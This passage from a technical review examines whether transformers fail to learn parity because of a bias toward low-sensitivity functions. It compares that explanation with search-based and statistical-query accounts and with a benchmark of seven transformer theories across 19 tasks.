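In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin varied the learning rate and weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. Because C depends exponentially on the weights, they expected the size of the weights to trade off against the logarithm of the blowup, and they found this trade-off for all four functions. For parity, longer strings required larger weights at the same blowup, or a larger blowup at the same weights. For the other three functions, the trade-off did not visibly depend on length. At 5 bits, parity behaved like the others.

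In networks learning parity on 25-bit strings, averaged over the 39 runs that converged, the loss stayed high and then suddenly dropped to zero, and sharpness jumped at the same moment. The blowup also rose abruptly, but only by a small amount. Afterwards, weight decay shrank the weights while the blowup grew exponentially, consistent with the trade-off. Sharpness fell from its peak but remained well above the level for less sensitive functions, even after 100,000 training steps without weight decay.

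We should expect some increase in sharpness whenever a network learns something. Before a network learns parity, its output is nearly the same for every string, so noise in the parameters has little to disrupt. The high level at which sharpness settles is therefore better evidence for the theory than the jump during learning.

In their last test, Hahn and Rofin examined whether transformers tend to learn less sensitive functions because those functions have flatter minima. They drew ten random functions on 10-bit strings and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. Each trained network then completed its function by labelling all 1,024 strings. The completed functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals, especially when the training set was small.

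They then trained new transformers on all 1,024 inputs, some with the original labels and some with the completed ones. The networks that learned the completed functions reached flatter minima, even when sharpness was measured only on the original training strings.

The result supports the proposed link, but a transformer produced the completed functions, so they may suit transformers for reasons other than their low sensitivity. A stricter test would compare them with functions of the same sensitivity from another source.

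### Inputs longer than those in training

A network might learn parity on short strings and still fail on longer ones. Training never reaches the ideal weights exactly, and Theorem 6 implies that a typical small error in the weights eventually makes the answers wrong as strings get longer, even if the ideal weights work at every length. In Chiang and Cholak's construction, for example, the weight of 1.002 gives the wrong answer for 500 ones but the right answer for 50, so training on short strings would do little to correct it.

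Transformers can fail on longer strings than they were trained on even when the function has low sensitivity. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to return the first bit of a string. Those trained on 10-bit strings did hardly better than guessing on 1,000-bit strings, because their attention was spread over more positions. If the first position has an attention score of 5 and all others have a score of 0, the first receives 94 per cent of the attention on a 10-bit string but only 13 per cent on a 1,000-bit string. The other positions together can then outweigh it.

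Multiplying the attention scores by log n solved this problem, and the networks reached perfect accuracy at 1,000 bits regardless of the length they had trained on. The same change also improved English-to-Vietnamese translation for models trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. Their BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 11.4 to 12.4.

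Parity has no such simple remedy. Hahn and Rofin note that Theorem 6 still applies when first-layer scores grow with log n. To read the first bit, a transformer needs enough attention on one position, but to compute parity it must preserve a tiny effect from every position.

### Limits of the explanation

The theorems describe the limit of very long strings and do not give a length at which parity becomes hard. Kövér and colleagues prove that if ε is positive and the weights stay bounded, no transformer can compute any non-constant function at every length while keeping a fixed margin between its yes and no answers. This applies to parity, but also to majority and the first bit, which transformers do learn at ordinary lengths. The case for sensitivity as the explanation therefore depends heavily on the experiments with short strings.

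Theorem 6 also assumes that C stays bounded as the strings grow, so it does not cover the four-layer transformer of Kozachinskiy and colleagues, whose positional encodings grow without limit. That transformer may still be fragile, because it has to pick out exactly the right position among n, but the theorem does not prove this.

Hahn and Rofin studied only encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. They left open whether the same limits hold for decoders such as GPT-2, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Their theory also covers only functions with a single output, while language models produce whole sequences.

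Finally, the theorems describe the loss landscape, not the path that training takes through it. They show that a random change to a parity solution usually breaks it when the strings are long, but gradient descent does not move in random directions, and it found parity solutions at 25 bits despite their sharpness. Predicting when it will fail would require a theory of how training approaches such solutions and how long that takes.

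## Is the preference already there before training?

A network with random weights computes a function of its input even before training. If that function usually has low sensitivity, training may only preserve a preference that comes from the architecture and the random weights. Researchers check whether sensitivity is usually low by drawing many sets of random weights and examining the resulting functions.

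### Random feedforward networks

In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) studied fully connected networks that classify a string of n bits by the sign of their output. They drew the weights and biases from Gaussian distributions. In the limit of very wide layers, the outputs at any two strings have a joint Gaussian distribution, and their correlation depends only on the share of bits on which the strings agree.

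For ReLU networks, the outputs at two neighbouring strings have a correlation of at least 1 − 2/n. Two Gaussian numbers with mean zero and correlation c have opposite signs with probability arccos(c)/π. The expected average sensitivity is therefore at most n · arccos(1 − 2/n)/π, or about 0.64√n. For 100 bits the bound is 6.4, compared with an average sensitivity of 8 for the majority function and 50 for a random function.

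De Palma and colleagues proved theorems about larger changes to the input. For an input of n bits, the nearest string with a different label is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) flips away, and the number of random flips needed to change the label grows in proportion to n. In simulations of networks with two hidden layers, changing the label took about n/3 random flips. For 784 bits, these formulas give a minimum average distance of about 4 flips to the nearest string with a different label, and about 260 random flips to change the label. For a random function, the nearest string with a different label is 1 flip away, and changing the label takes 2 random flips.

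They also searched exhaustively around 1,000 random 100-bit strings, using a new random network for each. Only 38 per cent had a neighbour with a different label, so the other 62 per cent had sensitivity 0. A random function on 100 bits has, on average, one string with sensitivity 0 among all 2^100.

Untrained networks tend to favor one label over the other, but this explains little of their low sensitivity. In a wide network with two hidden ReLU layers and no biases, two unrelated strings receive different labels with probability 0.34, compared with 0.5 if both labels were equally common. A random function that favored one label to the same degree would have an average sensitivity of about 34 on 100-bit inputs, while the network's is about 6.

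### Which functions are common?

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated the probabilities of individual functions for a network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. They drew up to ten billion sets of weights and counted how often each of the 2^128 possible functions appeared.

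The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(r · ln 2^128), which is about 1.1 per cent for the most common one. If this law held for every function, the probabilities would span about 39 orders of magnitude. The 2^64 most common functions, fewer than one in 10^19 of the total, would have half of the probability. But ten billion samples can test the law only for functions with probabilities above about 10^−10.

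The common functions had highly compressible lists of outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a bound from information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where K(f) estimates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b don't depend on f. The bound limits the probability of complicated functions but doesn't guarantee that simple ones are common.

Parity has a very short description, but De Palma and colleagues conclude that the probability that a random ReLU network computes it shrinks exponentially with n, the number of input bits. Random ReLU networks are therefore not biased towards every function with a short description, and in this case low sensitivity describes their bias better.

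### The activation function and the size of the weights

Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without biases by the same positive number rescales its output but doesn't change its sign, so the overall scale of the weights doesn't affect how the network classifies its inputs. Adding biases makes its outputs on different input strings more alike, which lowers sensitivity further.

Weight size affects how sensitive a network is when it uses S-shaped activations such as tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. With small weights, each hidden unit responds almost linearly to its input. With very large weights, each unit outputs almost exactly −1 or 1, so a tiny difference in its input can switch its output from one to the other.

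If flipping one input bit reverses a share p of the units in one layer, the correlation between that layer's outputs before and after the flip is 1 − 2p. The flip then reverses a share arccos(1 − 2p)/π of the units in the next layer. With 100 input bits, the share is 0.064 in the first hidden layer, 0.163 in the second and 0.264 in the third.

The table gives the expected average sensitivity on 100 bits for very wide networks without biases. A random function would have 50.

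| Hidden layers | ReLU | tanh with very large weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 16.3 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 43.5 |

De Palma and colleagues mention this exception. For tanh, the distances they study still grow with n at the same rates, but can shrink exponentially with depth for some weight and bias sizes.

Yang and Salman's 32-layer network is an extreme case because its odd-degree eigenvalues were all equal. When training adjusts only the last layer, these eigenvalues are also proportional to the average squared Fourier coefficients of the random network's output. The odd-degree part of that output therefore has an average degree of 3.5, the same as the average sensitivity of a random function on seven bits.

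In wide fully connected networks with random Gaussian weights, the preference for low-sensitivity functions can disappear but cannot reverse on average. The outputs for two input strings that differ in one bit never have a negative correlation, so flipping a bit changes the label with probability at most 1/2.

### Random transformers and LSTMs

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared the sensitivity of untrained transformers and LSTMs with random weights, mostly on 20-bit strings. They drew every weight either uniformly between −10 and 10 or from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Most of the transformers had very low sensitivity. The LSTMs were much more sensitive, though still less so than random functions.

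With Xavier initialisation, a standard method that gives wider layers smaller weights, both architectures now had low sensitivity, and transformers had somewhat lower sensitivity. This comparison is more relevant to training, which does not normally start from weights as large as 10.

The activation functions may explain part of the gap between LSTMs and transformers at large weights. An LSTM applies S-shaped functions at every token, so with large weights it may amplify small differences between inputs, much as a deep tanh network does. Transformers usually use ReLU or similar activations, and layer normalisation cancels much of the effect of weight size.

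Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest another explanation. They inspected the attention weights of random transformers and found that the heads behaved much like hard attention. Transformers with hard attention can compute only functions that small circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates can compute, and all such functions have low average sensitivity.

Transformers were less sensitive when they were wider or the strings were longer, while LSTMs stayed highly sensitive on strings of up to 200 bits. Adding layers made both architectures more sensitive, but transformers with 12 layers were still much more concentrated at low sensitivity than LSTMs with one.

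A search for parity on five-bit strings gave a similar contrast. Among ten million small random LSTMs, about one in 30,000 computed parity. Drawing functions evenly would produce it once in 4.3 billion attempts, so the LSTMs were about 140,000 times as likely to compute it. (The paper's figure of over 60,000 is lower because it rounds the odds to one in two billion.)

None of ten million random transformers computed parity, which suggests that parity is at least a hundred times rarer among them than among the LSTMs. This doesn't show that parity is rarer among random transformers than among functions drawn uniformly at random, because ten million such functions would almost certainly not include parity either.

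Some of the transformers' low sensitivity may come from giving most inputs the same label. On seven-bit strings, Bhattamishra and colleagues found that sensitivity correlated with how evenly a network divided the inputs between its two labels.

### What happens on very long strings

Kövér and colleagues proved that, on long enough strings, almost every transformer with weights in a bounded region has inputs where no single bit flip changes the answer. An output counts as yes if it is at least ξ, no if it is at most −ξ, and neither if it falls in between, where ξ is a fixed positive margin.

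No transformer can keep such a margin at every length on a non-constant function if the constant ε in layer normalisation is positive. Flipping one bit of an N-bit string then changes the output by at most C/N, where C does not depend on the string. Moving from no to yes requires a change of at least 2ξ, so a single flip cannot do it once N is greater than C/(2ξ).

The output can still vary with the input. A transformer that outputs the share of ones minus one half can distinguish strings of mostly ones from strings of mostly zeros. But if the output must differ from zero by any fixed margin to count as an answer, the transformer can't classify nearly balanced strings.

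Kövér and colleagues also bound the number of functions that such transformers can compute. If two sets of weights compute different functions, their outputs differ by at least 2ξ on some string, so the weights must be some minimum distance apart. Only a limited number of sets of weights that far apart fit into a bounded region. This limit is the same for every input length N, while the number of possible functions is 2^(2^N).

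If ε is zero, layer normalisation can magnify the effect of a flip without limit, but this requires a vector whose entries are nearly equal, which random weights seldom produce. For any given string, the probability that some single flip changes the answer is at most roughly N^(2 − (D−1)/(2L)), where D is the length of the vectors and L is the number of layers.

By adding up such probabilities over many strings and all lengths, they proved their main theorem. With probability 1, a random transformer has at least

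N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length N.

For a transformer with 768-dimensional vectors and 12 layers, the size of the standard BERT model, the exponent is 767/24 − 5, or about 27. For 1,000-bit inputs, the formula gives about 10^81 of the 10^301 possible inputs. With 64-dimensional vectors and the same depth, the exponent is negative and the bound is useless.

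The theorem also leaves "sufficiently large" unspecified. For the BERT-sized transformer, the formula exceeds the number of strings at every length from 2 to 207, so the guarantee cannot begin before 208 bits. The proof may require far longer strings, because N must also outgrow a constant that depends exponentially on the weights, as in Hahn and Rofin's bound.

### Parity, the first bit and majority

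Neither parity nor the function that returns the first bit has any inputs of sensitivity 0. The theorem therefore implies that randomly drawn weights have probability zero of computing either function for every large input length.

Yet in the 100-bit experiments of Kövér and colleagues, every transformer trained on the first bit learned it perfectly, while those trained on parity failed. Both results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns a single set of weights that must work at every large input length. At one fixed length, a transformer that computes the first bit with some margin usually still does so after a small change in its weights, so the weights that work fill a region of positive volume.

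Gradient descent can also approach a set that random sampling would never hit. For example, only one slope and intercept give the line through two points. A random draw has probability zero of finding them, but gradient descent can get as close as we like, which is usually enough at a fixed input length.

Kövér and colleagues conjecture that majority is different, because nearly all long inputs have sensitivity 0. They propose that the set of weights that compute majority at every length has positive volume. However, their bound for a single string appears to rule this out whenever (D−1)/(2L) is greater than 3.

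We can show this by choosing, for each length, one string with barely more 1s than 0s. Changing any 1 in that string to a 0 changes the correct answer. The probability that a transformer with random weights also changes its answer is at most roughly N^(2 − (D−1)/(2L)), and the sum of these probabilities over all lengths is finite. With probability 1, a random transformer therefore makes the correct change at only finitely many lengths. The same reasoning applies to any function that is not constant on long strings.

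The paper's use of "unlearnable" for functions such as the first bit is therefore misleading. In the limit, the theory treats parity and the first bit alike, and apparently majority too, but training at 100 bits separates parity from the other two. An explanation of that difference must show how quickly each function gets harder as strings get longer. Hahn and Rofin's results on average sensitivity come closer to doing this.

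### More than counting?

Kövér and colleagues point out that, on long strings, a random transformer has at least one input of sensitivity 0 with probability 1, compared with about 0.63 for a random function. So transformers don't have such inputs just because most functions do.

The two cases differ far more in the number of such inputs than in these two probabilities. A random function has only about a one in nine million chance of having ten or more such inputs, while the theorem guarantees a number that grows as a power of N.

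But this comparison assumes that the random function outputs 0 and 1 equally often. If each output is instead 0 with probability 0.6, independently of the others, a string and all its N neighbours have output 0 with probability 0.6^(N+1), so the expected number of inputs with sensitivity 0 is at least 0.6 · 1.2^N. For 2,000-bit inputs this is about 10^158, while the theorem guarantees only about 10^89 for the BERT-sized transformer.

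The average sensitivity of this lopsided function is 0.48N, almost as high as the usual 0.5N. A slight imbalance in the outputs would be enough to satisfy the theorem, so it doesn't show that random transformers have low average sensitivity.

Kövér and colleagues randomly initialised 500 transformers with each of four methods, including the two Xavier methods, and tested them untrained on 100-bit strings. The vast majority of strings had sensitivity at or near 0, and the average sensitivities were also close to 0. Transformers that gave almost every string the same answer would also produce this pattern. Comparing the tested transformers with random functions equally skewed toward one answer would show how much of the low sensitivity remains after accounting for that skew.

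### Does training keep the preference?

De Palma and colleagues trained 400 fully connected networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using black-and-white images of 784 pixels. After training, a random input was still about 4.3 pixel flips from the nearest input with a different label, as the theory predicts for untrained networks. In a similar experiment, correctly classified test images were about 10.5 flips from a different label, and misclassified ones only 2.3.

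Training thus left the networks' behaviour on random strings almost unchanged and made them less sensitive near most real digits. Training can also override the initial preference. De Palma and colleagues point out that a network that has learned to return the last bit of its input always changes its answer when that bit is flipped.

A more general argument for persistence treats training as a form of random search. Suppose we kept drawing random weights until a network fitted the training data exactly. The probability of ending with a particular function f that fits would be

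P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where S is the training set, P(f) is the probability that random weights produce f, and P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit. This is Bayes' rule, with P(f) as the prior. The data eliminate the functions that do not fit but leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. If gradient descent chose functions with similar probabilities, it would inherit any preference for low sensitivity among the functions that fit.

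In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether training finds each function about as often as Bayesian sampling does. They trained a fully connected network a million times to tell odd digits from even ones, each time on the same 10,000 images but from new random weights. They identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, which is enough to distinguish about 10^30 functions. For comparison, they drew a million samples from the Bayesian distribution of an infinitely wide network.

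In both cases, the same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the results. Each function's two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues also found a correlation for convolutional networks, an LSTM trained on film reviews and several variants of gradient descent.

The agreement is less striking than the figure of 10^30 makes it seem. Errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly the product of 100 separate probabilities, one for each image. Two methods will therefore agree on the most common functions if the same few images are difficult for both.

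Mingard and colleagues argue informally that gradient descent should more easily reach functions produced by a larger share of all possible weights. They do not prove this, but it is plausible when the shares differ by many orders of magnitude. Training settings also have some influence. With Adam, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average test error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent.

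Bhattamishra and colleagues rely on this result to argue that the low sensitivity of random transformers could carry over to trained ones, although none of the networks tested in the original work was a transformer.

The match between training and Bayesian sampling was much weaker when some labels were wrong. Mingard and colleagues randomised 20 per cent of the training labels. On 50 test images, the trained networks had an average error of 13.4 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for the Bayesian samples. Only 24.3 per cent of training runs reached functions that the Bayesian sampling also found, although these shared functions made up 99.3 per cent of the Bayesian probability.

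This is a serious problem for applying the argument to sensitivity, because the clearest difference between trained transformers and LSTMs appeared when all the labels were random. Sampling random networks doesn't solve it, because the probability that a random network fits 1,000 random labels is, on average, 2^−1000, so no practical sample would include one. The low sensitivity of typical random transformers is little evidence about the extremely rare ones that fit such data, which are the ones the Bayesian argument is about.

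## Which tasks do networks fail to learn, and does sensitivity predict them?

A bias towards low sensitivity does not fully explain which functions transformers fail to learn. Their failure on parity is consistent with such a bias, because parity has high average sensitivity. But they also fail on several tasks with low average sensitivity, including some that require computing the parity of only a few bits.

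### Full parity and hidden parity

The clearest contrast is between learning the parity of all 40 bits in a string and learning the parity of just four of them, at fixed positions that the network must discover from the examples. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 30,000 labelled strings for each task and tested them on 10,000 new ones. They tried many network sizes and learning rates and reported the best results.

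On full parity, transformers struggled even to fit the training set, while LSTMs learned the task easily. On parity over four hidden bits, transformers did well on new strings, but LSTMs fitted every training label and stayed near 50 per cent accuracy on new strings. The researchers used about 400 hours of GPU time looking for LSTM settings that would work.

They then made 5 to 20 per cent of the training labels wrong. Transformers still learned the hidden parity perfectly, and their training accuracy levelled off at the share of labels that were correct. At 20 per cent noise, the network's predictions differed from about 6,000 training labels, all of them wrong. Some transformers started to memorise the wrong labels after much longer training. LSTMs memorised them from the start and stayed at chance accuracy on new strings.

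A further experiment combined both tasks in one dataset of 15,000 strings. The first bit of each 30-bit string determined whether the label was the parity of all the bits or of four hidden ones. LSTMs fitted all the training labels, but on new strings they got full parity right and were at chance on hidden parity. Transformers got hidden parity right on new strings and were at chance on full parity. Their training accuracy stopped at about 75 per cent, as expected if they learned half of the data and guessed on the rest.

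LSTMs also had trouble with sparse functions other than parity. When the label was the majority of five hidden bits or the value of one fixed bit, they fitted the training data, but their accuracy on new strings fell below 75 per cent once the strings were long enough. Transformers stayed nearly perfect on strings of up to 200 bits for majority and 700 for the single bit, even with substantial label noise. Transformers also learned all ten random functions tested, each of which depended on five of 50 bits, with 10 per cent of the training labels wrong.

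For transformers, these results match the order of average sensitivity. It is 40 for full parity, 4 for the hidden parity, about 1.9 for the majority of five bits and 1 for a single bit. But LSTMs learned full parity, the most sensitive of these functions, and failed on the single bit, the least sensitive, when the strings were long. Sensitivity therefore can't be a general measure of how hard a function is for neural networks to learn.

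The full sensitivity profile predicts learnability less well here than average sensitivity does. The theorem of Kövér and colleagues rules out sparse parities and single-bit functions on long enough strings, yet transformers learned to return a single bit from 700-bit strings.

### Does low sensitivity explain the success on hidden parity?

Bhattamishra and colleagues say that sensitivity does not predict which tasks networks fail to learn, at least not directly. They think the bias towards low sensitivity could be related to networks' success on sparse functions, but do not claim that one causes the other.

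A strict bias toward low sensitivity would lead to the wrong function. As with random labels, the function that outputs 1 only on the training strings with label 1 fits the data, and its average sensitivity is nearly 0, compared with 4 for the hidden parity. A learner that minimised sensitivity would learn something like this function and perform at chance on new strings. Some other bias must lead transformers to the four relevant bits.

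With four hidden bits out of 40, a transformer could learn the right function from as few as 2,500 examples, but with 1,000 examples every run overfitted. With five hidden bits out of 100, the researchers could not get transformers to generalise well, even though this function's average sensitivity is only 5 and its normalised sensitivity is 0.05, half that of the 40-bit task.

Transformers mostly lost their advantage over LSTMs when the length of the input varied. Bhattamishra and colleagues inserted a third symbol, 2, at random places in each string. The network had to ignore the 2s and compute the parity or majority of five hidden bits among the rest. The 2s never affect the label, so the task still has low sensitivity in an informal sense. Both architectures did well on inputs shorter than about 40 tokens for parity and 100 for majority, but failed on longer ones. Transformers did better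 only when the lengths varied very little.

The task is probably hard because the relevant bits no longer have fixed positions. A transformer can learn to attend to the 17th token, but to find the 17th bit among an unknown number of 2s, it must first count the bits. Average sensitivity does not measure this difficulty.

### Why hidden parities are hard to find

The failures on hidden parity also have an explanation that doesn't involve sensitivity. Suppose the label is the parity of bits 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a learner guesses bits 1, 2, 3 and 5. With bits written as +1 and −1, the guess times the label is x₄x₅, because the other bits cancel. This product is +1 for half of all strings, so the guess matches the label half the time. A guess with three of the four bits right is no more accurate than one with none right, so the learner can't improve its guess one bit at a time.

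This is a theorem in Kearns's statistical query model. A learner in this model can only query the average of some quantity over all examples, and each answer may contain a small error. Gradient descent works roughly this way, because each step uses a gradient averaged over a batch. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that such learners can do little better on hidden parities than by trying every subset of bits.

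For four bits out of 40, the number of subsets is

(40 · 39 · 38 · 37) / (4 · 3 · 2 · 1) = 91,390.

There are about n^k/k! ways to choose k bits out of n when k is much smaller than n. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) gives the minimum number of queries as order n^k and describes a version of gradient descent that matches this minimum. A transformer can still learn the 40-bit task in fewer than 10,000 training steps, because each step computes a derivative for every parameter and so counts as a very large number of queries.

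The difficulty depends on how the learner uses the data. Each labelled string gives one linear equation, modulo 2, in 40 unknowns, which record whether each bit belongs to the subset. About 50 strings are usually enough to solve for them by Gaussian elimination. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* notes that even gradient descent can escape the limit if its gradients are accurate enough and the network's architecture is chosen for the purpose.

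The elimination method fails when some labels are wrong, and computer scientists believe that large noisy problems of this kind are hard for every algorithm. But this problem has only 91,390 subsets, so a computer can check them all. At 20 per cent noise, the right subset matches about 80 per cent of the labels, while every other subset matches about half. So although the transformers' success with noisy labels is impressive compared with LSTMs, it doesn't contradict the theory.

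Other sparse functions give the learner partial information. If the label is the majority value of five hidden bits out of 200, each of those five matches the label about 69 per cent of the time, while every other bit matches it half the time. The learner can therefore find the relevant bits one by one, without searching the roughly 2.5 billion possible subsets of five.

### Where the two explanations disagree

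The table compares the two explanations on the parity tasks that Bhattamishra and colleagues tried.

| Task | Average sensitivity | Possible subsets of that size | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 4 hidden bits out of 20 | 4 | 4,845 | learn | learn |
| Parity of 4 hidden bits out of 40 | 4 | 91,390 | learn | fail |
| Parity of 5 hidden bits out of 100 | 5 | 75,287,520 | fail | not reported |
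| Parity of all 20 bits | 20 | 1 | learn | learn |
| Parity of all 40 bits | 40 | 1 | fail | learn |

Average sensitivity barely changes between the second and third tasks, but the number of subsets grows more than 800-fold. The search explanation therefore predicts the failure of transformers on the third task. It also fits the LSTM results on the first two tasks, which have the same average sensitivity.

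In full parity, a learner that knows every bit counts doesn't have to search for the relevant ones, yet transformers still fail at 40 bits. Sensitivity explains this failure much better than search difficulty does. Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that solutions to full parity become very sharp as strings get longer, whether or not the learner knows which bits matter.

The majority function also separates the two explanations. On 101 bits, its average sensitivity is about 8, almost the same as that of the parity of eight hidden bits, so a theory based on average sensitivity predicts that the two are almost equally hard to learn. But each bit matches the majority about 54 per cent of the time, which a few thousand examples are enough to detect. For the hidden parity, there are about 200 billion possible subsets of eight bits and no partial information to narrow them down.

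An even cleaner test would compare the parity of 4 hidden bits out of 40 with the parity of 36 hidden bits out of 40. Choosing which 36 bits to include is the same as choosing which 4 to leave out, so both tasks have 91,390 possible subsets, but their average sensitivities are 4 and 36. If transformers learned the first and failed on the second, sensitivity would explain the difference better than the number of possible subsets.

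Neither explanation accounts for the reversal between transformers and LSTMs, since both learn by gradient descent. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that each is suited to different tasks. An LSTM can easily keep a running parity, but for a hidden parity it must also keep track of its position in the string. A transformer can use its position encodings to find the relevant bits, but it has no simple way to keep a running parity. They say they do not know exactly why LSTMs memorise instead of finding the hidden bits.

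### A limit based on noise stability

A theorem from 2022 combines the two explanations. In it, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, relate the error after training to the target's noise stability. Let Stab(f) be the noise stability of f when each bit flips with some fixed probability below 1/4. For a function f that outputs +1 and −1 equally often, they show that

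error ≥ 1/2 − (γ · t · √E · A / σ) · Stab(f)^(1/4).

Here E is the number of connections in the network, t the number of training steps, γ the step size, A the largest gradient allowed, and σ the size of the noise added to each gradient. The error is half the average squared difference from the target, so a network that always outputs 0 has an error of 1/2.

If the flip probability is just under 1/4, the stability of parity on n bits is about 2^(−n). For a network with 10,000 connections that takes 10,000 steps of size 0.001, with A equal to σ, the factor in brackets is 1,000. The bound for parity on 40 bits is then below zero and therefore useless, but on 60 bits it guarantees an error of at least 0.47. The stability of majority stays near 1/3 however long the string is, so the theorem never rules out learning majority.

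The theorem assumes that the relevant bits are hidden as well as that the function is noise-sensitive, so it doesn't prove that noise-sensitive functions are hard in themselves. It adds n irrelevant bits to the n that matter and requires starting weights that treat all input positions alike. This rules out starting weights chosen to compute the target function. Abbe and colleagues explain that the result would otherwise be false for full parity, because there is only one such function and a two-layer network can start with weights that compute it.

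The proof uses cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two versions of the target whose relevant bits are chosen independently at random. For a parity of k hidden bits out of n, two versions have correlation 1 if they use the same subset and 0 otherwise, so the cross-predictability is 1 divided by the number of subsets, or 1/91,390 for four bits out of 40. It directly measures how hard it is to find the relevant bits, while noise stability only gives an upper limit on cross-predictability. The theorem covers fully connected networks, so it doesn't explain why transformers and LSTMs differ.

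### Seven theories tested on 19 tasks

The broadest test so far is *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, October 2026), which compared seven theories of what transformers can do. Six concern whether any setting of the weights can solve a task at every input length, and the seventh, sensitivity, concerns whether training will find such a setting. The researchers took the sensitivity theory to predict that a task is hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length, and easy otherwise.

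The 19 tasks included parity, majority, sparse functions, looking up an item by its position, adding binary numbers, matching brackets and finding paths in graphs. Sensitivity could be used to make predictions for only nine of them, because it applies only to functions of random bits.

In the main experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained each four-layer transformer on inputs of one size, between 8 and 256, with up to 65,536 examples and five random starts for each setting. They rescaled accuracy so that the best constant answer scored 0 and a perfect network 100 per cent, except on addition and brackets, where the answer is a whole sequence. A task counted as easy if at least one run reached 90 per cent at size 256. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, a rescaled score of 90 per cent means that 95 per cent of answers are right.

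The table gives the number of correct predictions for each theory. The last column covers only the nine tasks for which sensitivity made a prediction.

| Theory | How it models a transformer | Correct out of 19 | Correct out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Programs that count earlier positions and compare the counts | 16 | 8 |
| Star-free | Attention picks one position and looks only backwards | 15 | 7 |
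| AC⁰ | Shallow circuits of AND and OR gates | 12 | 5 |
| BAPO | Limited information passes from earlier to later tokens | 12 | 5 |
| TC⁰ | Shallow circuits that can also take majority votes | 10 | 5 |
| MPC | Many computers exchange short messages for a few rounds | 10 | 5 |
| Sensitivity | Training has difficulty with sensitive functions | no prediction for 10 tasks | 6 |

Sensitivity correctly classified six of the nine tasks as easy or hard, only one more than if it had predicted that all nine were easy. The additional task was parity, which was the only task sensitivity predicted to be hard and the one that inspired the theory.

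C-RASP made the best predictions both overall and on the nine tasks. A C-RASP program can compute majority by counting the ones and zeros and comparing the counts, but no such program can compute parity at every length. Most of the tasks were hard, which favours theories that tend to predict failure, but C-RASP also correctly identified six of the eight easy ones. Two of its three errors were on tasks that require finding a token by its position or content, which its programs cannot do efficiently.

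The details of the nine tasks show where sensitivity went wrong.

| Task | Prediction from sensitivity | Prediction from C-RASP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are all bits 1? Is any bit 1? | easy | easy | easy |
| Majority | easy | easy | easy |
| Parity | hard | hard | hard |
| Look up one symbol by its position | easy | hard | easy |
| Look up two bits and compute AND or OR | easy | hard | hard |
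| Look up two bits and compute their parity | easy | hard | hard |
| AND or OR of two hidden bits | easy | easy | easy |
| Parity of two hidden bits | easy | easy | easy |
| Binary addition | easy | hard | hard |

In the lookup tasks, the input ends with the positions of the bits to read. The transformers could not learn to look up two bits and compute their parity. They learned AND and OR up to sizes of 16 to 64, and might have learned them at larger sizes with more data. All three tasks depend on equally few bits, so average sensitivity does not explain the difference. Partial information might explain it, because if one of the two bits is 0, their AND must be 0, whereas a single bit reveals nothing about their parity.

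The parity of two hidden bits barely counts as easy. At each input length of 64 bits or more, at most one of the 25 runs succeeded. Average sensitivity is 2 at every length, while the number of possible pairs grows from 28 for 8 bits to 32,640 for 256 bits, so the search explanation fits the decline much better than sensitivity does.

For addition, the prediction and the experiment used different versions of the task. Altabaa and colleagues calculated the sensitivity of checking whether a proposed sum is correct. A random proposal for two eight-bit numbers is wrong 511 times out of 512, so this function is almost constant and its average sensitivity is about 0.1. The networks had to write out the sum instead, but sensitivity makes the wrong prediction for that version too. Each digit of the sum depends strongly on the two digits in its column, half as strongly on the next pair to the right,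 a quarter as strongly on the pair after that, and so on. The average sensitivity of a digit is therefore less than 4 at any length.

Even the correct prediction for "Are all bits 1?" depends on which inputs are used to measure sensitivity. On uniformly random strings, the function's average sensitivity is close to zero. But the researchers chose training inputs so that both answers were equally common, which meant that half of the strings were all ones. Flipping any bit of such a string changes the answer, so average sensitivity on these inputs is slightly more than n/2. Transformers learned the task easily even though this sensitivity grows in proportion to n, as it does for parity.

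### Does the failure on parity support sensitivity?

Three theories besides sensitivity correctly predicted that parity would be hard to learn, because their simplified transformers can't express it. Real transformers can, so this doesn't explain why they fail. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the true cause, because the networks could not fit even the training data. With eight-bit strings and the largest training set, training accuracy ended between 49.7 and 59.1 per cent.

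This shows that training failed, but it isn't strong evidence that sensitivity was the cause. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, and the network saw each about 2,000 times. Hahn and Rofin's theorem concerns very long strings, and their transformers learned parity on strings of up to about 30 bits. Those transformers trained on about 20 times as many examples in total, so the failure at eight bits may come from shorter training or other differences in the set-up.

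Altabaa and colleagues ran two further experiments. In one, they trained on sizes from 8 to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256, using 27 combinations of network size and position encoding. Sensitivity correctly predicted the results on five of the six tasks it covered, and C-RASP did so on all six. No single position encoding worked for every task, which neither theory takes into account.

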